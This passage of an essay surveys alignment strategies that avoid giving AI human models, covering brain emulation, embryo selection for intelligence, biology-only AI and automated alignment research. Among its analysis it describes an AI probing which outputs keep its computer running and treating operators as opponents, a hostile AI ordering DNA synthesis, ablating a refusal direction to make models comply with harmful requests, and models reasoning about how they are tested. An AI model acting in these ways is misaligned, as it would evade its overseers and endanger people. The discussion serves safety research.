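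Simulations show how much a wiring diagram leaves out. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole fly brain in which each neuron adds up signals from its neighbours and fires when the total reaches a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* says the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, but the study was about feeding and grooming, a small part of what a fly does.

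Eon Systems, where Shiu works, connected this model to a simulated body in March 2026. The virtual fly walked, cleaned itself and fed, but it relied on some shortcuts. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), a separate model supplied the visual signals, and the engineers chose a few neurons to control movement: two for turning, one for forward speed and one for extending the mouthparts. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that when Eon announced the result, it had published the code for the brain model but not for the connection to the body, which was the new part.

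After the male fly's wiring became popular online in September 2026, programmers had it playing video games within days. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote that nobody has uploaded a fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he reports that most of the demonstrations whose source he could find lacked a full loop from sensing to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained too heavily on one track and hardly used its vision. A more careful hobby project, boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), connects all 166,700 neurons to a webcam and a small walking machine. On a home graphics card, it runs at 1.46 times the speed of a real fly.

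Computing power is no longer the obstacle to emulating a fly brain. But most models of this kind have fixed connections, so they can't learn, and they leave out most of the chemicals that change how neurons respond. Nobody has faithfully emulated even the worm *C. elegans*, although it has only 302 neurons and biologists published its wiring in 1986.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. A superintelligent AI could do much of the work faster, but it would still have to grow cells, process tissue and test animals. The 2026 memo's author estimates six months if everything works the first time and the project spends about $10 billion, and more realistically over a year. The longer estimate exceeds the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues expect the United States to have if it stops alone. A project that began only once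 it had a very capable AI would probably need an agreement with its competitors before the fifty researchers could start.

### Specifying error at the level of cells

The instruction to minimise simulation error sounds technical, but someone has to define the error. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal starting point. If x(t) is the state of the brain at step t and I(t) is its input, then

x(t + 1) = f(I(t), x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

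where f is the rule that changes the state and g turns the state into the output O(t). A simulation has to produce the right output, while an emulation must also follow the rule f. The rule acts through individual cells, so engineers can test it on individual cells. They give a living neuron a series of electrical inputs, record when it fires, and require the model neuron to fire at the same times. None of this mentions people.

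An emulation cannot match a brain exactly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny differences growing until the emulation and the original do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the emulation's errors be smaller than the brain's random noise, so that the emulation does something the original might have done.

This standard is weaker than it looks, because systematic errors don't partly cancel out as random ones do. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs, and each varies randomly by 10%. If the variations are independent, the total varies by only 0.1%. If the model also makes every input 1% too strong, each error is well below the noise at that synapse, but the total is off by 1%, ten times the noise in the total. The specification therefore has to limit the average error across large groups of cells as well as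 the error in each one. Such shifts can matter a lot. Antidepressants and tranquillisers, for example, act on molecules throughout the brain and can change how people feel and remember.

Learning is even harder to specify. The memo separates how neurons respond over milliseconds to seconds from how their connections change over hours and days. Researchers understand the faster responses fairly well. An emulation without the slower changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form lasting memories. Researchers can't watch these changes in a brain, because the microscopes that show enough detail destroy the tissue. They would have to grow many neurons, treat them differently and examine each once. A million such measurements might cost $100 million and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion, and nobody knows how many they would need.

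The measurements suit an AI without human models because it could learn a great deal from isolated cells without finding out what anyone believes or wants. It could also simulate a tiny piece of tissue in molecular detail, remove details one at a time, and see which removals change the result. The approach depends on some scale existing below which the details stop mattering. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they accept that emulation is infeasible without it.

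### Animals, tissue samples and the first human test

Animal tests can reveal many errors before anyone scans a person. If a mouse learns a maze before its brain is scanned, the emulated mouse should remember that maze and be able to learn a new one. Engineers can score both results without describing a human mind. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend first emulating worms, young zebrafish and flies accurately, with wiring, molecular and activity data from the same individuals. After mice, a cautious project might continue to monkeys, which would make the test more relevant to people. But an AI that studied how monkeys form alliances and deceive each other would also learn things that its developers wanted to leave out.

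Living samples of human tissue could show whether human cells follow the same rules as mouse cells. But a sample of one cubic millimetre has lost its connections to the rest of the brain and can't produce behaviour such as conversation. Researchers could use it to detect a wrong rule for a synapse, but not to detect that an emulated person becomes confused after a month.

The developers also have to decide how much brain tissue the AI may simulate in its own tests. Arbital discusses a "nonperson predicate", a test that approves a computation only if it is certainly not a person. The test would also have to approve enough simulations for the work to continue, and nobody has such a test. A size limit, such as one cubic millimetre of human tissue at a time, would be easier to enforce, but any limit low enough to confidently exclude persons also excludes the brain-wide interactions that engineers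 most need to check.

Eventually, people have to run an emulation of a complete human brain. The scan kills the person, so the testers need a volunteer who accepts this, or a brain donated by someone who has just died. They also need records from before the scan to compare with the emulation. Friends could ask about shared memories, and psychologists could repeat earlier tests of skill and personality. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for an individual emulation is that its activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's. Testers might apply this standard over a week, but they can't apply it to the fifty researchers' long careers, because nobody knows how a healthy person thinks after 500 years.

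If the emulation fails the test, someone has to correct the design. Suppose the emulated person answers every question correctly but no longer cares about her children. Telling the AI this would give it information about human motives, and it would need more such information to find the cause. The operators could instead tell it only whether each test passed or failed, but twenty such results would carry at most 20 bits, too little to teach the AI much about people or to help it much in repairing the brain. Alternatively, human neuroscientists could trace the problem to a group of cells and ask the AI for a better model of those cells. This would preserve the division of labour, but it would require the understanding of the whole brain that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

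Cellular tests seem good enough to get a project to its first human test, but not to replace that test. If the human test succeeds, the operators will have a complete model of a human on their computers. An AI that gained access to it could experiment on the emulated person thousands of times to find out what persuades them. The safest course would be to shut down the AI that designed the equipment before running any human emulation.

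### Brain-like AI before emulation

A detailed brain scan could be dangerous even if nobody runs it as an emulation. Arbital's list of existential catastrophes includes one in which a complete scan of a human brain reveals how the cortex and cerebellum work, which quickly leads to brain-like AI without human values. Such an AI would be easier to build than an emulation because its developers wouldn't have to reproduce anyone's memories or personality. They would only need to find the brain's learning method and train it on something else.

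The order of the stages makes this worse, because a project collects its scans and cell measurements before it has a validated emulation. Keeping the human scans secret would help only partly, since the mouse maps that the project needs for practice also show how a mammal's cortex works. But researchers can have a wiring diagram without understanding it, as the worm shows. If emulation needs little understanding, it might arrive before anyone can extract the brain's learning method.

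How much this danger matters depends on what other AI exists. In 2026, companies are making rapid progress without copying brains, and the 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would speed up advanced AI by only about a day. The danger would be greater under an agreement that stopped ordinary AI development. The memo cites Carlsmith's (2020) central estimate that 10¹⁵ FLOPS might be enough to do the brain's cognitive work, which is a thousandth of what the least demanding emulation in the table above needs. About 15 H100s could supply that, and the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 without monitoring. A published brain algorithm could therefore undermine the agreement that gave the emulation project time to work.

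### People who change, suffer or misuse their speed

The fifty researchers would start with human values, which is the main attraction of using them, but they might not keep those values. The memo compares an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules to a person who has been on a drug for a long time and is still recognisable, but has a different personality and emotions. A larger error might produce someone who is effectively drunk or insane. At 10,000 times normal speed, the researchers would live another nine years while their operators were away for an eight-hour night.

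Even a perfect emulation would live in strange conditions. The emulated researchers would have only one another for company and could not hold an ordinary conversation with anyone outside. Sandberg and Bostrom think that simple virtual surroundings would be enough for testing, but that a person might find them confining, with too little to see and feel. Convincing surroundings would take little extra computing power, but they would not relieve the researchers' loneliness, and an emulated person in distress might suffer for years before an operator noticed. The operators could restore an earlier copy, but if the emulations are conscious, this might amount to killing the person who had lived through those years.

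The researchers could also use their speed against the people outside. They would understand human psychology, unlike the AI that built their computer, and could spend a subjective month preparing each sentence of a negotiation. If they had access to their own software, they might copy or alter themselves. The restriction on the AI would not prevent any of this, so the project would be relying on fifty people to stay honest while holding far more power than anyone has had before.

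The operators could reduce the danger by running the researchers more slowly, isolating their computer and letting out only results that others can check. They could also run several copies of a researcher in separate environments and compare their conclusions, which would reveal random drift but not a flaw shared by all the copies. At 100 times normal speed, a subjective century takes a year, and an eight-hour night lasts about a month for the researchers. That speed would still be a large advantage if competitors had stopped, and it would make supervision and the computer much more manageable.

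The memo's author questions whether an emulated human would be more trustworthy than an AI, since developers can inspect and test AI systems more thoroughly than brains. This is a fair objection to choosing emulations over an AI that developers have already aligned. In Arbital's scenario, however, nobody has aligned an AI yet, so emulations of fifty carefully chosen people seem a better choice than an AI with unknown goals, provided that the emulations are accurate.

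### Running a tree of consulting humans

Garrabrant mentioned a more extravagant use of the same technology in his conversation with Shah. He imagined turning Jupiter into a supercomputer, inventing a way to scan brains and running a literal HCH. In HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an idea of Paul Christiano's, a person gets a question and a limited time to answer it, and may pass smaller questions to copies of herself. Each copy works under the same rules, so the consultations form a tree. Garrabrant called the plan silly and offered it only to make the discussion concrete.

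Christiano's related proposals for AI train a system to approximate such a tree, which gives the system a lot of information about human reasoning. With emulation, the people in the tree do the reasoning. The AI only has to provide the scanner and the computer, so it doesn't need human models.

If each person asks ten smaller questions, a tree with six levels below the first person contains 1,111,111 consultations. At one hour per consultation and 10¹⁸ FLOPS per person, the computation would take a data centre with a million H100s almost two years. Adding another level would increase this to about 19 years, so a much larger computer, such as one the size of Jupiter, would be useful.

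Every copy starts from the same scan and stops after an hour, so the emulation has to stay accurate for only an hour, instead of centuries as with the fifty researchers. Testers can also compare an hour's work with what the person did before the scan. But a blind spot in that person would appear in every copy, and some problems may not divide into pieces that someone can solve in an hour. The project would also create over a million lives, each an hour long, to answer one question.

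## A biology-only AI for raising human intelligence

A project that cannot emulate researchers to make them think faster could try to produce people who think better. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky replied in TIME that this was far too little and called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. If he could write the laws freely, he might allow one exception, for AI systems trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, not on internet text, and not to "the level where they start talking or planning". He would drop the exception immediately if it complicated the halt at all.

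The article doesn't explain the purpose of the exception, but Yudkowsky's later work suggests one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, again call for a halt and suggest human intelligence enhancement as one of the more hopeful things to pursue in the meantime. People much more able than today's best researchers might solve alignment themselves. They might also be better at recognizing unworkable ideas before anyone tries them, which matters because Yudkowsky expects the first serious failure with a superhuman AI to kill everyone.

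A biology-only AI is a natural example of an AI without human models, since it is not trained on the text from which language models learn about people. The limit on planning is harder to enforce. In the same article, Yudkowsky warns that a laboratory could cross an important threshold in AI ability without noticing. He also describes how a hostile AI could use biology to act outside the internet, by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins on demand. A biology-only AI might have much of the knowledge this takes, so its safety depends heavily on it not making plans of its own.

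### Choosing among embryos

The simplest genetic method is to create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), predict the intelligence of each and implant the one with the highest prediction. The prediction is a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many DNA variants. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) modelled how much this method could raise intelligence.

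The paper assumes that the genetic part of IQ varies among siblings with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, compared with 15 points for IQ in the whole population. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, this was a cautious choice from a range of 7 to 11. One way to get 7.5 is to suppose that genes account for half the variance in IQ and that half of this genetic variance lies between siblings, which gives 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5.

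On average, the best of 10 random draws from a bell curve is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. With perfect genetic prediction, choosing the best embryo would therefore gain about 11.5 or 18.8 points over choosing one at random. Real scores capture only part of the genetic variation. If a score explains a share R² of the variance in IQ through genes that act directly on the child, the expected gain is

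gain = i × 15 × √(R²/2)

where i is 1.54 for 10 embryos and 2.51 for 100.

| Share of IQ variance explained | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (perfect genetic prediction) | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |
| 19% (claimed by a company in 2026) | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 14% (one estimate of the most that such scores can achieve) | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 4.9% (an older score) | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The lowest two percentages come from a geneticist's critique, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. The company is Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up that advertises a gain of 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring embryos in a batch of ten. Parents who don't use the score would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the expected benefit is about 7 points. Nucleus also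 adjusted its 19% for errors in the short test it used to measure intelligence. The adjustment is reasonable because parents care more about ability than about one test result, and it may explain why the figure exceeds the critic's maximum.

These gains are averages, and any particular choice may turn out badly. The genetic score for height predicts much more accurately than the one for intelligence, but in real families with up to 20 children, the child with the highest height score was the tallest only a quarter of the time. In September 2026, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal.

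Few patients have ten good embryos to choose from, and the best one may not survive storage or implant successfully. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, estimates that using a 2016 polygenic score to choose the best of ten embryos would gain about 3 IQ points. Accounting for losses in two real groups of IVF patients reduces the estimate to 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other. A better score would raise these figures, but much of the potential gain would still be lost.

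The children also need time to grow up. An embryo chosen in late 2026 would be 20 in 2047, probably with several years of training left. The method is useless to a project that is only months ahead of its competitors, but it suits a long halt much better. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years or more, in which case people born at the start of the halt could contribute before it ends.

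### Going beyond the present range

Embryo selection in 2026 is close to the unreliable 5-IQ-point treatment that Arbital does not count as decisive. A decisive method would have to produce people whose intelligence is clearly beyond the present human range.

Small gains in average IQ can still produce more very able people. Among 10,000 children with an average IQ of 100, about 14 would have an IQ above 145. If selection raised the average by 7 points without changing the spread, about 57 would. The increase would be valuable, but most of the added people would be like those who already work on hard problems. Gene therapy that brings everyone up to 120, which Arbital treats as a borderline case, might likewise change society without producing any researchers better than today's best.

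Shulman and Bostrom's more powerful proposal is iterated embryo selection, which fits several generations of breeding into a few years:

1. Test a number of embryos and select those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which might take six months or less.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large enough, then implant the final embryos.

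If every round gained 7 points, ten rounds would take about five years and add 70 points. That is almost certainly too optimistic, because selection uses up the useful variation among the original donors. The scores may also stop working far outside the range in which researchers tested them. In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, people three standard deviations above the mean on the score did about one to two standard deviations better in cognitive and educational outcomes as adults. The relation was linear, with no sign of a qualitative difference in cognition at the top. Nobody knows whether it stays linear at scores higher than anyone has ever had.

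The cost-benefit analysis compares iterated selection with other methods:

| Method | Possible gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among hundreds of embryos | 15–30 points in practice | Making eggs in the laboratory |
| Iterated embryo selection | Potentially far more | Turning stem cells into sperm and eggs repeatedly and reliably |
| Edit embryos | No known limit | Few edits are safe, and nobody knows which variants to change |
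| Synthesise a genome | The most that genes allow | Errors, and a cost of about $1 billion |
| Clone a very able person | 45–60 points, but never above the donor | Laws, taboos and little research on humans |

EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* also identifies making sperm and eggs from stem cells as the main difficulty. According to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight, another embryo-testing company, considers this technology a priority even for ordinary selection because an IVF cycle yields so few embryos. If iterated selection became possible in 2036 and ten rounds took five years, the first children would turn 20 in about 2062.

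These obstacles are mostly in cell biology, so an AI would probably help more by finding a reliable recipe for making human eggs than by improving polygenic scores. Selecting among ten embryos with even a perfect score gains only 11.5 points, whereas the recipe would make much larger gains possible. People would still have to test it in cells and animals, and then wait for the children.

### Enhancing adults

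Enhancing adults would avoid most of the delay, and adults can consent. In 2023, two contributors to LessWrong proposed sending gene editors into the brain to change many variants linked to intelligence. Nobody has tried this in people. The most relevant success came in 2025, when doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease by correcting a single mutation in his liver cells. Editing the brain for intelligence would require hundreds of changes in billions of neurons, and might achieve little if the variants mainly affect the brain while it is developing.

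Other methods have better evidence but don't seem powerful enough. A 2018 analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each extra year of education adds roughly 1 to 5 IQ points, but alignment researchers already have many years of it. Stimulants can help people concentrate, but they don't reliably improve reasoning in healthy, able people. Brain implants let some paralysed people control computers with their thoughts, which is very different from improving their thinking. A biology-only AI might find something stronger, and volunteers could test it within months. For now, the proposals for adults could produce results much sooner than embryo selection, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

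### What biological models can do

Several recent systems come close to what Yudkowsky described. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. It predicts likely DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text. In its developers' tests on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, it distinguished harmless variants from potentially harmful ones with over 90% accuracy. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, also from 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA as input and predicts how a change in the sequence would affect the activity of nearby genes.

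Such models can also write genomes. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported using Evo models to design about 300 genomes for a small virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of them produced working viruses. Such capabilities can be misused, so Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data.

A bacterial virus has about 5,000 letters of DNA, while a human genome has 3 billion and takes decades to show its full effects. DeepMind said it had not designed or validated AlphaGenome for predicting traits from a person's genome. The models are more likely to help with editing. Porneso (2026) points out in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that almost all the variants in polygenic scores lie in stretches of DNA with no known function, and that it is difficult to find out which ones cause anything. Selection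 can use a variant that merely tends to accompany the causal one, but an editor has to change the causal variant itself. A model that predicts what each variant does inside a cell could shorten the list of candidates considerably.

MIRI's current proposal, an agreement described by Scher and colleagues, may allow few larger models of this kind. Training the largest version of Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula. That is more than twice the agreement's limit, so developers would need an exception to build another model of that size.

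### Which data about people the AI needs

A model can't identify which variants raise intelligence from DNA alone. It needs the genomes of many people along with some measure of how well they think. Nucleus used data on about 500,000 people for its intelligence score and tested the score against results from a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. For this task, "without data about people" therefore has to mean without data about what people believe, what they want, or how they behave.

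A test score reveals only a little about a person's mind. The test has 13 questions, so a total score carries less than 4 bits of information. Scores for half a million people would take up less than 250 kilobytes, and would show which people do well without showing how anyone reasons or could be persuaded. Developers would still have to be careful about adding other traits, because the same method could predict anxiety or willingness to take risks from a person's DNA. Such predictions are closer to the knowledge developers want to keep from the AI.

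The scores also contain hidden information about society. People with similar genes tend to live in the same places and share social and economic circumstances, as Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains, so a variant can appear to affect intelligence because it is common in richer families. Comparing siblings removes much of this error without requiring the AI to understand wealth or class, since siblings grow up in the same home. The scores also appear less accurate in these comparisons, and according to *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, the drop mostly affects cognitive and behavioural traits.

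Sibling comparisons don't help when society changes. Porneso notes that a score for educational achievement derived from women in the 16th century would predict nothing about education today. Current scores come mostly from data on Europeans and predict less well for people of other ancestries. Someone who understands these limits has to decide where a score still applies.

People also have to decide which traits to select for. An IQ test is a convenient specification because a computer can mark it, but a good alignment researcher also needs patience, honesty and a willingness to abandon a favourite idea. An AI that optimises only the test score may neglect these qualities, and adding them to the specification means giving the AI data on character.

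### Objections to selecting children

Professional bodies mainly object that polygenic embryo screening is unproven. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine stated that doctors should not use it in the clinic for now. Some geneticists reply, correctly, that a score can predict a trait even if nobody knows how the variants work. But the prediction still has to be accurate enough to justify the cost and physical burden of IVF, especially for someone who could conceive without it.

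Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, worries more about the children. Parents may form false expectations and treat a child as a product, and people with unwanted traits may face more stigma. He asks policymakers to consider a ban, though they might eventually allow cautious use against serious diseases that appear late in life. Defenders of selection usually answer that reproductive choices belong to parents, and that choosing among existing embryos doesn't alter any embryo. This reply is weaker for iterated selection, which creates many embryos only to use their cells and produces children who may be only distantly related to the people who raise them.

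A programme meant to produce alignment researchers would worsen the problem of expectations, because its organisers would want the children to do a particular job. The organisers could not ethically force anyone to do it. If one in twenty chose alignment research, the programme would need 1,000 children to get 50 researchers, and the organisers would have to treat the other 950 as equally successful. With adult volunteers, they would know beforehand who wanted to do the work.

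Enhanced people might also speed up dangerous AI. MIRI's *New Paper*, which announced Shulman and Bostrom's work, described iterated selection as possibly the only technology besides emulation that could raise human intelligence enough to substantially change the odds of getting safe AI first. MIRI could not tell whether it would raise or lower those odds. A smarter humanity might be wiser, but building AI is easier to divide among many people than making it safe, so a large increase in talent could help the builders more. A halt that lasted until the enhanced people had finished their work would address much of this worry, although some of them might be very good at evading it.

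## Alignment research

Enhanced people and emulated researchers are both meant to solve alignment. Giving the problem to the AI itself would be simpler, but Hubinger (2020) argues in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that STEM AI is the only one of the 11 that can't do this work. STEM AI is supposed to be safe because it doesn't think about humans at all, and Hubinger counts working out how to align AIs with humans as thinking about them. Several of the other proposals use human judgement from the start, for example by having two AIs debate in front of a human judge.

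The argument depends on how much the developers forbid. Arbital's behaviorist genie also must not model AI minds in detail, including its own. Arbital concedes that this restriction blocks several obvious ways to make progress on alignment, even on the limited problem of identifying what people mean by a particular order. If the developers forbid only models of people, some alignment research may still be possible, because the field includes very different kinds of work.

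### Preferences and acceptable behaviour

An AI can't find out what people want without learning about them. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without defining a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one in each pair. A program learned to predict these choices, and the robot learned to move in ways the program predicted the person would prefer. This took about 900 choices, which contain at most 900 bits of information. The program is a human model, though the only information it contains about the person is their taste in backflips. A program that predicted which medical advice people would endorse after careful thought would need far more information about them.

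Judging whether a model behaves acceptably also takes knowledge of people, though not always much. A computer can check whether an agent deleted a file without permission. It is harder to decide whether the agent misled its user about why a task failed, because that depends on what the user would have understood.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that do a lot of "metagaming", or reasoning about how they are being tested, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One might expect the opposite, since a model could behave better when it knows it is being tested. What the model thinks the test is for helps to explain the difference. An AI that does not model humans could count the ignored warnings, but it would have difficulty explaining the result because it would have trouble working out what a model thought its examiners wanted.

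### Reverse-engineering networks

Reverse-engineering a neural network means working out how its numbers produce its behaviour. This doesn't require any knowledge of people if the network has learned nothing about them. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They found that it represents the numbers as angles on circles and adds them by combining rotations, using identities such as

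cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

An AI without human models could do the same kind of work on networks that play Go or predict protein shapes.

The networks that most need study are language models, which learned from human text. Hubinger quotes Chris Olah, a pioneer of this kind of research, who compares a neural network to a telescope. An observer learns something about the telescope, but what they learn about the stars is more remarkable. Olah says that studying a network's internal representations may similarly reveal more about its data than about the network. For a language model, that data is largely a record of what people think and how they talk to one another.

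Some alignment research can avoid modelling humans. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that whether a chat model refuses a request depends largely on a single direction in its internal activity. They found the direction by averaging the activity produced by harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Removing this direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A system that understood none of the words could do the subtraction, but people would have to sort the requests into the two groups and recognise that the comparison was worth making.

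Explaining more surprising behaviour requires human concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds. The model then behaved like a 19th-century person in other ways, such as asserting that a woman's place is in the home. Someone who knows that certain names went with certain social attitudes can at least make sense of this. An AI that had never learned about people would see a change in bird names followed by a seemingly unrelated change in statements about women.

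The AI could instead develop its tools on networks trained without human data, and people could then apply them to language models without showing the AI the results. But the tools might not transfer. A network that adds numbers does not lie, so it is no use for testing a lie detector. Networks that learn poker by playing against themselves do bluff, which makes them a better test, but an AI that studied them would also learn how one agent deceives another.

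### Proofs and estimates of what a network will do

Proving limits on a network's behaviour is the part of alignment research that looks most like theorem proving. It differs from verifying ordinary software mainly in that nobody wrote down the network's steps, so the proof has to start from the trained weights.

Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is. A computer can do this if the input is four numbers from 1 to 64, because there are only about 17 million possibilities. But a text of only ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷ possibilities, too many to check. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, looking for shorter proofs about small networks that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers. The shorter proofs relied more on understanding how the network worked, and a more accurate understanding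 gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure added up as the proof moved through the network. This is discouraging for proofs about large language models, which have many more places for such errors.

Some researchers therefore want good estimates instead of proofs. Rare events are the hardest to estimate. If a model does something dangerous once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it. In another 2024 study, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested two kinds of method on small language models. One searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the probability afterwards. The other measures the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to extreme cases. Both did better than random testing, and the search did best. *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions*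 (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) also addresses the problem of rare outputs.

Calculating how often a model produces a given output requires no knowledge of people, but choosing a useful output to ask about does. "How often does it help someone build a weapon?" is a more useful question than "How often does the model output word number 4,217?", but it is not exact. The probability also depends on the inputs the model will receive, and a realistic collection of inputs reflects what users are likely to type. People could supply that collection as lists of numbers, along with a program that recognises the dangerous output. Calculating these probabilities is the part of alignment research that best suits an AI without human models.

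### Agents and decisions

The theory of agents and decisions doesn't mention humans. For example, a 2014 result by Christiano, Yudkowsky and others concerns programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. The programs can read each other's source code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots play each other, a theorem of mathematical logic implies that each finds the proof it needs and cooperates, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

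In the question period after Garrabrant's 2021 conversation with Shah, a participant asked whether thinking about agents in general counts as modelling humans. The participant suggested that it might not, and that decision theory might be more or less all that AI safety requires. In that case, an AI could solve alignment without modelling humans. But the participant also doubted that such an AI would be safe. Even if it didn't know that humans exist, it might attack any agent running the simulation around it.

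An AI could begin such an attack without knowing any psychology. Suppose it notices that its computer stops after some outputs and continues after others. It could infer that something is choosing between them, treat whatever is choosing as an opponent in a game and look for outputs that keep the computer running. At first it would be much worse at this than a system that had read about people, but it would learn something from every response its operators gave.

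Garrabrant replied that thinking about agents in general is "already scary, but not as scary" as thinking about humans. Shah said that anyone who wants to exclude all the reasoning an AI could use to betray its operators should probably exclude general reasoning about agents too. This would rule out decision theory. Garrabrant wondered whether some parts of agency could be kept and others left out. For instance, a system might decide how to divide its computing effort, which is a little like being an agent, without representing itself. He was not sure that this would be enough for powerful work.

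Shah's line seems right for open-ended research. But a narrower arrangement might be acceptable, in which people state a theorem about programs like FairBot and the AI only searches for a proof. The AI would still learn something about strategy, but nobody would ask it to invent a general theory of how to deal with other agents.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 human researchers

The AI systems that do alignment research in 2026 are language models, which contain a lot of knowledge about people. Anthropic wants them to take over well-specified problems so that human researchers have more time for vaguer and riskier ones. In Anthropic's first experiment of this kind, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, and a server gave each idea a numerical score.

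A larger test followed in August 2026, with Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten alignment failures, one at a time, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. For each failure:

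1. four agents surveyed the published research;
2. five researcher agents proposed training methods and wrote each one up before seeing any result;
3. monitoring agents checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour;
4. an approved method trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip;
5. a separate program scored the trained model, and the researcher agents shared the result and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

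The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of three to five such shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, whereas its ordinary average would be 53%.

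The methods worked on all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour from another.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts, while the humans had one attempt each and never saw a result. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they add that the best of 150 noisy scores will tend to be too high.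 Some headline figures also exaggerate the difference. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average and the humans' proposals 20%, but Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

In a more informative comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and 30 from the agents' own, and the two groups did about equally well. Once the benchmarks were in place, the agents did not seem to need a human to choose the direction.

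The fixes had side effects that the tests could easily miss. In the main run, instruction-following scores fell for every failure, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the check on general ability, which had so few questions that it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The study's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, claimed that the methods preserved general capability. The later version, which has a more modest title, says that they "largely" did.

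In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was the target here, not an independent test, so the result may partly reflect a method fitted to Petri. Nobody outside the original team appears to have replicated any of these results yet, although the code is public.

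### Which of the scores depended on people

Chen and colleagues automated all the scoring in their study, but many of the scores still relied on knowledge of people. They used fixed rules, AI judges that graded free answers, and graders that assessed whole interactions. An AI judge can score an answer as quickly as a fixed rule can, but it relies on what it learned about harm or honesty from human writing.

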